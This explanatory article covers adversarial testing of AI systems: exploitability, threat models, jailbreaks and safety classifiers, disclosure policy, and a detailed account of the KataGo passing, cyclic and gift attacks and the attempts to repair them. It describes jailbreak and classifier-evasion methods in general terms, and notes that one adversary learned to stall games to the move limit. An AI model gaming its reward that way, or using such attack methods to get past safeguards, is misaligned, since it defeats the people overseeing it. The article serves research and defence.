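# Adversarial attacks on AI systems: how researchers find exploits, disclose them and help repair them

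## What it means to attack an AI system for research

Adversarial testing of an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. The people who do this include academics, developers' own staff, government testers and independent researchers. Their targets range from image classifiers and game-playing programs to the language models behind chatbots. When the attackers have the developer's permission, the work is usually called red-teaming. A working attack can be dangerous if someone misuses it, so the finder also has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much to publish.

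Research on attacking AI systems is older than chatbots. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) dates the first published attacks on machine-learning algorithms to 2004 and cites a count of more than 1,900 papers between 2014 and 2020.

### Average performance and the worst case

Developers mostly measure a system by an average, such as its accuracy on a test set or its win rate against a pool of opponents. A rare failure barely changes that average, but an attacker deliberately looks for such failures. If a classifier errs on one input in a million, an attacker who finds that input and can keep submitting it will get an error every time.

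An AI system that performs very well on average can still fail in the worst case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that beat a Go program far above human level, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. Go should have been the most favorable test for the program, because Go programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

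### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of worst-case weakness, called exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average payoff a player can secure against any opponent by playing perfectly. If one player's policy (their way of playing) is fixed, the opponent who earns the most against it is called the best response. The exploitability of the fixed policy is the best response's expected payoff minus the value of the game.

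Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same move earns, per game:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
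| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Mixing the three moves gives a weighted average of the three rows, so no strategy does better against the victim than always playing paper, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

A rock-paper-scissors player who favors rock will break even in the long run against opponents who choose at random, just as a perfect player would, so no number of these games would expose the fault. Always playing paper exploits it, but this is a terrible strategy in general because anyone who notices can play scissors every time. Researchers call a strategy like this an adversarial policy. It makes one particular victim fail without being strong otherwise, and in practice a program usually learns it by training against that victim.

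Strong opponents can also miss a weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to play Leduc poker, a miniature game that researchers use because they can solve it. The program lost 0.72 per game against an opponent trained with CFR+, a standard method for approaching perfect play. Best responses, the strategies that win the most against the program, would have won about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than they would win against a player acting at random. Near-perfect play protects the player using it but isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

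### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response requires working through the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with around 10^14 decision points, and out of reach for Go, with around 10^170. So researchers train an adversary instead. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can search for the policy that earns the most. The true best response earns at least as much as any policy this search finds, so the adversary's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

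The bound can be loose. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues knew the true figure, their learned attackers recovered between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of it. In a larger poker game, they used the same method against a victim that always calls, and it won 1.61 of a possible 2.33 big blinds per game, or 69 per cent (the big blind is the larger forced bet). An older search method built on a hand-written poker rule won 2.31. Against a victim that acts at random, the learned attacker won 8.71 of a possible 8.80, and the older method only 5.69. Anyone running just one of these attackers would have underestimated one of the two victims by about a third, and could not have known this from the result alone.

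Nobody knows the true figure for a real AI system. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one proves only that this attacker, with this method and this much effort, didn't find any. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of the problem. The researchers trained adversaries to compete against simulated humanoid robots, for instance by trying to block their way, and the adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Further training protected a victim against the adversary it had already met, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary.

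Exploitability is also a crude measure when a game can only be won or lost. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since somebody can beat either of them every time. But learning to beat the strong program takes more work, so a useful test has to record how much work an attack took as well as whether it succeeded.

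### The parts of a test

Researchers need to describe exactly which system they attacked. For a Go program, the description should include the version of the network and how many moves ahead it may search. Commercial language models are harder to specify. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. The result of an attack on one of these is weak evidence of how the same attack would work on the others.

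The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker can see, do and spend. In the Go attack the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, and the victim did not learn during the contest. Access comes in three levels:

- Black-box: the attacker sees only the system's outputs.
- Grey-box: the attacker can also query some of the internals. Wang and colleagues could run the victim's network on any position they liked, but could not read its weights, the learned numbers inside it.
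- White-box: the attacker has the whole model.

These levels are not entirely distinct. Spring and colleagues cite work showing that, in special cases, an attacker who can only query a model can rebuild it to machine precision.

Their larger complaint is that threat models in machine-learning research are often unrealistic. In operational security, a threat model describes what attackers have done or can do. Machine-learning researchers often just declare one, and the popular choices are those that make the mathematics tractable. Much of the literature assumes that the attacker can alter an image only very slightly, but on most computers a person who can change a file can change every part of it. A proof of robustness under that assumption may be correct and still offer little protection against such a person.

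An attacker's budget covers computing time, queries, working hours and money. Wang and colleagues note that without a limit, one could "attack" a Go program just by spending longer training a better one. They wanted an adversary that exploits a specific weakness, so they looked for results in which the adversary beats the victim but loses to an ordinary player that the victim beats.

The last two elements are the success criterion and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the failure. In a game, the rules determine what counts as success. With a language model, somebody has to decide whether a vague or half-correct answer to a dangerous question counts, and a stricter grader will report a lower rate for the same attack. The reported rate also depends on how many attempts the budget allows. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a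 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so either figure can be an honest description of it. Even 300 independent failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent, and they provide no evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

Because of that last gap, researchers put great weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat the specific defence being tested. A defence can do well against older attacks merely because their inventors had never seen it. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences.

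### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. It commonly consists of extra text wrapped around the forbidden request, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

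A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. One from the early days of ChatGPT could be attached to almost any question, whether about hacking or chemical weapons. Other jailbreaks work for only one or a few prompts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) consider universal jailbreaks the greater concern, though how to score a jailbreak's seriousness is disputed.

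A safety classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. An attacker then has to get the same request past both the main model and its classifiers.

Attacking an AI system isn't a zero-sum game with a known value, so exploitability can't be carried over as a number, but the reasoning behind it still applies. A high refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests is an average, and an attacker can rephrase those requests. Developers use a finite set of examples to fit the line between what a model answers and what it refuses, and CNAS argues that some exploitable gap will always remain because no model generalises perfectly. Blocking more requests helps only partly, because developers who tighten safeguards against strong attacks often block harmless requests as well. A test of a safeguard should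 report both the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

### How software security handles a flaw

People working in software security had to decide what to do with dangerous findings decades ago. On 2 November 1988, a self-spreading program called the Morris worm crippled much of the early internet. Two computer scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA led an improvised response. A permanent Computer Emergency Response Team was established at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, according to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, has acted ever since as a go-between for people who find flaws and the companies that have to repair them.

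By custom, researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre forwards a report to the affected companies as soon as practical and publishes 45 days after receiving it, whether or not a fix exists. It has kept that default since CERT/CC (2000) announced it. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing an established standard. CERT/CC defends publishing unrepaired flaws on the grounds that researchers with no responsible route feel they have to go public on their own to make the company act.

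Elsewhere, 90 days became the common embargo, but it began to shrink in late 2026. Since 2021, Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, had given companies 90 days to fix a flaw and then 30 more for the fix to reach users. On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days, as Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure*. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Language models have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same bug during the embargo, and attackers can now work backwards from a published fix to a working exploit almost at once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed on 16 November, with much the same reasoning. For flaws the company reports from January 2027, the embargo will be 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise.

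The two policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not whether attackers will find it. Both policies set timetables for ordinary software bugs but not for jailbreaks.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique label for one flaw in one product. The non-profit MITRE runs the scheme, which had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. Much routine work depends on these labels. For example, Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require an agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" in practice means having a CVE identifier.

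CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is no longer the latest, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do anything. It also depends on whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

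### Why a learned flaw fits the system badly

All of this assumes that a product has an owner who can remove the defect. Some learned flaws fit that assumption. Spring and colleagues mention a CVE entry for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple says it fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple controlled the product and could ship a new version. But there are few precedents. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) names only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems that MITRE recognises.

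Flaws in AI systems are usually hard to repair because nobody can point to a faulty line of code. A programmer can fix a missing length check by adding it, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour spread across a model's weights. A developer who retrains the model or adds a classifier makes the failure rarer but can't be sure of having removed its cause. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. According to the note, models trained this way "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with them. Gradient descent has no owner to notify and no patched version to install. Spring and colleagues went through the CVE rules clause by clause and concluded that the flaw deserved an identifier, but several of CERT/CC's own analysts thought it was better described as a general category of weakness.

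CVSS worked no better in the same exercise. Analysts are supposed to score the reasonable worst case, which for an algorithm used everywhere can be very bad, such as a self-driving car crashing. The attack can come over a network, needs no privileges and requires nothing from the user. Even with harm to confidentiality set to none, the score was 10.0, the maximum. Models trained with the algorithm would presumably also score above 9, and if nearly everything is rated critical, the scores no longer help anyone decide what to repair first. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault.

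Checking a repair is also difficult. Language models respond with some randomness, so the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Longpre and colleagues observe that these models have no clear division between an exploited and an unexploited state. Most run on the developer's servers, where outsiders often can't tell which version they are using. When an attack stops working, the researcher may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or swapped the model, or whether the attack failed by chance.

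Embargoes are also disputed, because an embargo only makes sense if the developer can fix the flaw before it ends. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across disciplines, and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking a known family of attacks within weeks is a much smaller job than making a model robust, and an embargo only has to allow time for the first. Academic machine-learning researchers, however, have tended to publish attacks without warning anyone.

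A flaw found in one AI model may need to be reported to several companies, because models from different companies often share a weakness and one jailbreak may work on several of them. Flaws in shared protocols have long posed the same problem in software, and CERT/CC exists partly to bring in all the affected companies at the same time. AI developers who receive a report do not pass it on by default. According to Longpre and colleagues, the person who found the flaw has to report it to every company separately, through forms that require different information and define a reportable flaw differently.

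## KataGo: how a weak player was trained to beat a superhuman program

The attack on the Go program KataGo built on simulated-robot contests in which Gleave and colleagues first trained adversarial policies. Most earlier attacks on neural networks changed the victim's input directly, for example by adding faint noise to an image. Attackers outside the laboratory can rarely do this. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the pixels its camera records. So the researchers let their adversary influence the victim only as any opponent could, by moving its own body where the victim could see it.

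Gleave and colleagues used as victims robots that another group had trained by self-play, a method in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. That training had lasted between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave's team froze each victim, so that it stopped learning, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. It was fair to assume a frozen victim, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged.

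In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while the adversary did so in 86 per cent. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, and the runner then won 99 per cent of games. Hiding an ordinary blocker's position made the runner do worse. The adversary was therefore winning through its effect on what the runner saw. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough.

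The method did not work against every victim. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents did. The contests also did not show whether much stronger programs had similar faults.

### Go and KataGo

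In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones from the board. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

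KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals practise with it. It has two parts. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores how the game might continue. It starts from the current position and walks down the lines of play it has already examined until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

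V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate of the positions examined so far after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gave that move. N counts the positions in the tree from the current point onwards, n(c) counts those from move c onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves that have a high network probability but have barely been searched. Go programmers measure search in visits per move, and more visits make a stronger player. During self-play the network learns to imitate the search's choices, which improves the next round of searching.

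The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player without any search. They estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 Elo points above the world's top player at the time. A 600-point gap predicts about 97 wins in 100 games.

### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, as the earlier team had frozen its robots. They trained their adversary much as KataGo had been trained, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method of combining a neural network with tree search. But the adversary played its training games against the frozen KataGo instead of against itself, and it searched differently.

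An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose replies by the same standards as the searcher, so it assigns little value to a plan that works only if the opponent blunders. The adversary's search instead chose KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network on the position and sampling from its output. The researchers needed grey-box access to do this. The adversary could then find moves that would be terrible against a sound player but excellent against KataGo.

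The adversary's model of KataGo included the network but not the search. The team also built a version that simulates KataGo's search at every step, but this takes a great deal of computation. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using a million would need up to 600 million simulated visits per move. A Go expert on the team studied ten games that the adversary lost using the model without search. In four of them, it could have captured the decisive group at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo rescue the stones, in some cases because its model had not predicted the rescue.

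An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers trained theirs against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased that network's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. By then the adversary had to win three-quarters of its games before each increase.

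Its tactics changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network when that network played without search, by capturing large groups that had run short of liberties. It almost never won when the network used 4,096 visits of search. From about 270 million steps, it relied mostly on the ring-shaped trap described below. It did not win consistently against an opponent using search until nearly 500 million steps. By then its traps took more moves to close, which usually put them further ahead than the search reached.

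Training the final adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 days on the same measure, so the attack used at most about 14 per cent as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even that version took more than three years of computing on a single chip.

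### The passing attack and the argument over rules

The first exploit the team found was much simpler, and many Go players refused to accept it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, presented at a workshop in 2022. They reported winning more than 99 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and more than 80 per cent when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman.

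This adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, apart from a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead, meaning that they could not avoid capture if play went on, and would remove them, giving KataGo an easy win. But the match uses a slightly modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, an automatic scoring system. This version removes stones only if an algorithm can prove them dead, so the scattered stones stay on the board. An empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody under these rules, so KataGo gets no credit for most of its territory and the adversary wins with its corner.

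In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several Go players called the result a technicality. They argued that KataGo had won by every rule that humans use, and that the researchers had made it play a different game from the one it was built for. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules among others, and that its network receives the current rules as part of its input. The team had also switched off the option that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. One critic went through the definitions and withdrew the objection. Another participant pointed out that KataGo avoids the mistake when it is allowed to search more, which would not happen if it were simply playing by other rules.

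A second objection was better supported. It held that the network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check, so a mistake that a little search corrects is hardly a flaw in the whole program. One participant reported that Wu had tried to reproduce the attack and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. The figures Wang and colleagues published in 2023 are closer to Wu's finding than to the original 80 per cent. Their passing adversary won 15 per cent of games against KataGo with 8 visits, or 88 per cent when it also simulated KataGo's search. Even with that simulation, it won only 8 per cent at 16 visits, and the attack failed at 32 visits or more.

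Both sides had a point. The passing attack posed no danger to people who used KataGo normally, but the network's error was real and very large. In 250 games without search, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, yet it won only 1.2 per cent of the games.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers wrote the patch partly to keep their training from getting stuck on this one trick. When they trained a new adversary against patched victims, it learned a different way to win.

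### The cyclic attack at the board

The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones in open play. It starts with a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring with more stones, so that the ring is caught between the adversary's stones inside and outside it. If KataGo doesn't break out or capture some of those stones, the adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

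In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10, and a strong human would have agreed. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to encircle KataGo's surrounding ring of stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring for more than a hundred moves after that, and people who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. After move 189 the ring could no longer escape, and the game was lost. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

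The cyclic attack wins by capturing KataGo's stones, so it does not depend on how dead stones are scored. The patched KataGo plays on until the territory is settled and still loses. The adversary also beat KataGo without the patch, and did so slightly more often when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. Testing without the patch was necessary because the patch had introduced a weakness. In some positions neither side should play in a shared area, since whoever moves first there loses stones. An unpatched KataGo passes, but the patched one has to move and loses them. A separate adversary learned to exploit this weakness, and it was useless against the unpatched program. One participant in the LessWrong discussion looked at the new games and judged that they answered the complaint about technicalities.

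Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games. The researchers tested this by taking positions with such a ring and altering one or two stones to break it, while keeping the best move and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently, and the internal differences were concentrated in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. The ring itself therefore seems to trigger the error, but the experiment could not settle why the network learned to misjudge rings.

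### How often it worked

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. The adversary won 36 of its 50 games at 10 million visits, which is consistent with a true win rate of about 58 to 84 per cent, so it very probably wins more often than it loses. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

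More search does help KataGo. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of those positions. But the adversary had also learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move every time.

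The researchers also tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent could beat KataGo. Simple programs that played around the edge of the board, moved at random or mirrored KataGo's moves won some games when KataGo played without search. None of them worked well once KataGo searched with four or more visits per move. KataGo can cope with most strange play, so the adversary had to find a particular kind that it handles badly.

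Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other programs to see whether they shared the weakness. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings the team considers superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat either program.

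### Humans on both sides of the board

Much stronger evidence of a shared weakness came from Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert. He studied the adversary's games and played the strategy himself, without computer help during the games. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to the project's page *Human games*, he also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He even beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt and Sai.

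Pelrine's results weaken the assumption that an attacker needs access to the target's network. Training the adversary required millions of queries to KataGo's network, but a person who understands the resulting strategy only needs to be able to play against the program. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy on a program that anyone can download, then use it against a private one.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also played the passing adversary twice and won both games by more than 250 points. The first adversary was modelling Wang as KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have changed the results, because it often failed even against other versions of KataGo. They also let the public play the first adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked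 it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### What the team released and when

The researchers made nearly all of their work public. Their code repository, *Go Attack*, contains the software and links to the trained models and the training data. Their website has game records that visitors can step through move by move. The public bot on KGS let players check two of the main claims: that the adversary could beat strong bots, and that ordinary people could beat the adversary.

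The researchers disclosed the cyclic attack in December 2022, according to *Beyond the Board*, a later article about their work on defences. They gave Wu game records to use in training. On 15 December he told other Go programmers that he had spent several hours preparing ring positions for KataGo to practise on, and its main training run began using them that month. It is less clear whether Wu heard about the attack before the public did. According to the 2023 paper, KataGo's first defence came after the team had published an earlier version of the work.

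An embargo would have protected little, because KataGo's code and weights were already public and anyone with enough computing power could have run the same search for flaws. Someone could misuse the attack to win online games unfairly, but nobody's safety depends on KataGo. Full publication let other people confirm the result within months, and Wu reproduced both the passing and the cyclic weakness. The next part covers his repair and later discoveries, such as the non-cyclic "gift attack".

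### Does "superhuman" still fit?

One explainer of the research is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and its subtitle adds that strong human players beat the strongest programs. Wang and colleagues call the same programs superhuman, by which they mean that KataGo would beat the best humans in ordinary play. Their evidence for this is good but indirect. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Wang's team assumed that ELF OpenGo was therefore strongly superhuman and worked out KataGo's level from its results against other programs.

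That calculation assumes strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. Elo ratings depend on this assumption, and the adversary violates it by beating KataGo but losing to a novice. The ratings predict results well among players who are all trying to play good Go, but they predict almost nothing about an opponent trained to exploit one program.

The dispute is partly about what a fair contest is. A human professional who lost to a trap would avoid it in the next game, whereas a frozen program falls for it every time, and its opponent can practise against it without limit. Pelrine's win could reasonably be described as preparation beating an opponent that couldn't prepare, but most AI systems in use are in the same position, because attackers can keep trying against the same model. "Superhuman" fairly describes KataGo's average results against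 humans, but it doesn't mean that no human can beat KataGo or that its errors will be too subtle for a human to notice.

The weakness had remained through about three years of heavy public use, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited it before. But Wu pointed out to the team that Go players had already found other ways to beat programs of this type. The automatic method for finding such a weakness in a top program was new, and so was the size of the resulting blunders.

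### Searching for positions instead of training an opponent

A trained adversary tends to settle on one exploit. Wang and colleagues had to block the passing attack before their method found the cyclic one. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MADRID that instead searches for many different starting situations in which the victim plays badly, without training an opponent.

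The researchers tested MADRID on TiZero, a program that controls a team in a simulated football game and had taken 45 days to train. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups arrangements of the players and ball by which cell the ball is in. It begins with random arrangements, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and measures how badly TiZero does from the new positions. For each cell, it keeps the arrangement from which TiZero has done worst so far, then repeats the process.

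The measure is regret, the difference between how well the best possible team would do from a position and how well TiZero does. Nobody knows the best possible team, so Samvelyan and colleagues substituted 51 reference teams: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots. A team gets 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 if there is no goal. The estimated regret is a reference team's average score against TiZero minus TiZero's average score against itself from the same position. If a reference team scores in three of four attempts and concedes none, while TiZero against itself averages zero, the estimate is 0.75. A reference team that is weak overall can still expose an error if it does better against TiZero from that position than TiZero does against itself. As with a trained adversary, the estimate is only a lower bound on the true regret.

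The search turned up positions in which TiZero wasted chances near the opponent's goal, mishandled the offside rule or scored own goals. A developer can learn more about where a program is weak from a range of errors like this than from a single exploit. However, MADRID can place the players anywhere, which a real opponent can't do, so some of its positions might never arise in a match. The cyclic adversary had to start from an empty board and lead KataGo into the losing position using only legal moves, so its wins are better evidence of what a real opponent could do.

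## KataGo: what happened when the flaw was repaired

David Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022, and a year later its strongest network no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether it could also withstand adversaries trained after the repair. They tested Wu's retrained networks and two defences of their own, which were nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining and a program built on a different type of neural network. The attack method was the same as before, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

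Every defended program lost to a new adversary. The cost figures in the table show all the computing that went into each adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a percentage of the computing that went into its victim. The original attack's figure is 10 per cent, lower than the 14 per cent given earlier, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training took more computing. Wang and colleagues ran the May 2023 test.

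| Defended program | Victim's visits per move | New attack | Adversary's wins | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
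| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Because rings hardly ever come up in self-play, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from hand-written ring positions. KataGo played both sides from there and used search to find which stones would die, and the network learned from the result. The share grew from 0.08 per cent to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other rings that KataGo misplayed and Wu added them.

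To attack the December 2023 network, the researchers took the adversary that had done well against the May 2023 network and trained it further against newer KataGo networks as they came out. The resulting cyclic adversary nearly always built the same arrangement of stones inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's retraining had blocked other variants of the attack.

They disclosed this attack and the gift attack described below, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. The repair worked against those specific attacks. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary, which had won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200.

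The researchers then trained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network instead. This took 293 days of computing on one V100 chip, less than 1 per cent of what the network's own training had taken. The new adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won three-quarters of its games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still climbing when they stopped training it. Most of the 9 per cent of computing shown in the table went into the earlier adversaries it was built on.

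### The gift attack

The researchers wanted an exploit that didn't involve a ring, so they trained the gift attack from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring trap. At one stage of training, it dragged out 59 per cent of its games to the move limit, where the software scores the board as it stands. The researchers suspected that it might learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They counted games that reached the limit as losses, then as worse than losses, and the stalling stopped.

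In the finished attack, KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally recapture one stone immediately, but Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that the recapture would do this. The capture saves one of the adversary's groups that would otherwise have been lost. In a game analysed on the project page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first let the adversary capture two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. It did so again at move 344, which saved one of the adversary's groups, and at move 366, which decided the game.

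This mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives a signal marking the moves those rules forbid. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, which may be why the network didn't learn the exception. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so his repair probably didn't create the flaw.

More search quickly fixes the problem because KataGo has to look only a few moves ahead. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December network is superhuman at 64 visits. The attack still works at 512 visits, but its win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024. Pelrine, who had copied the original attack by hand, won with the gift attack only when KataGo was limited to a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

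### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

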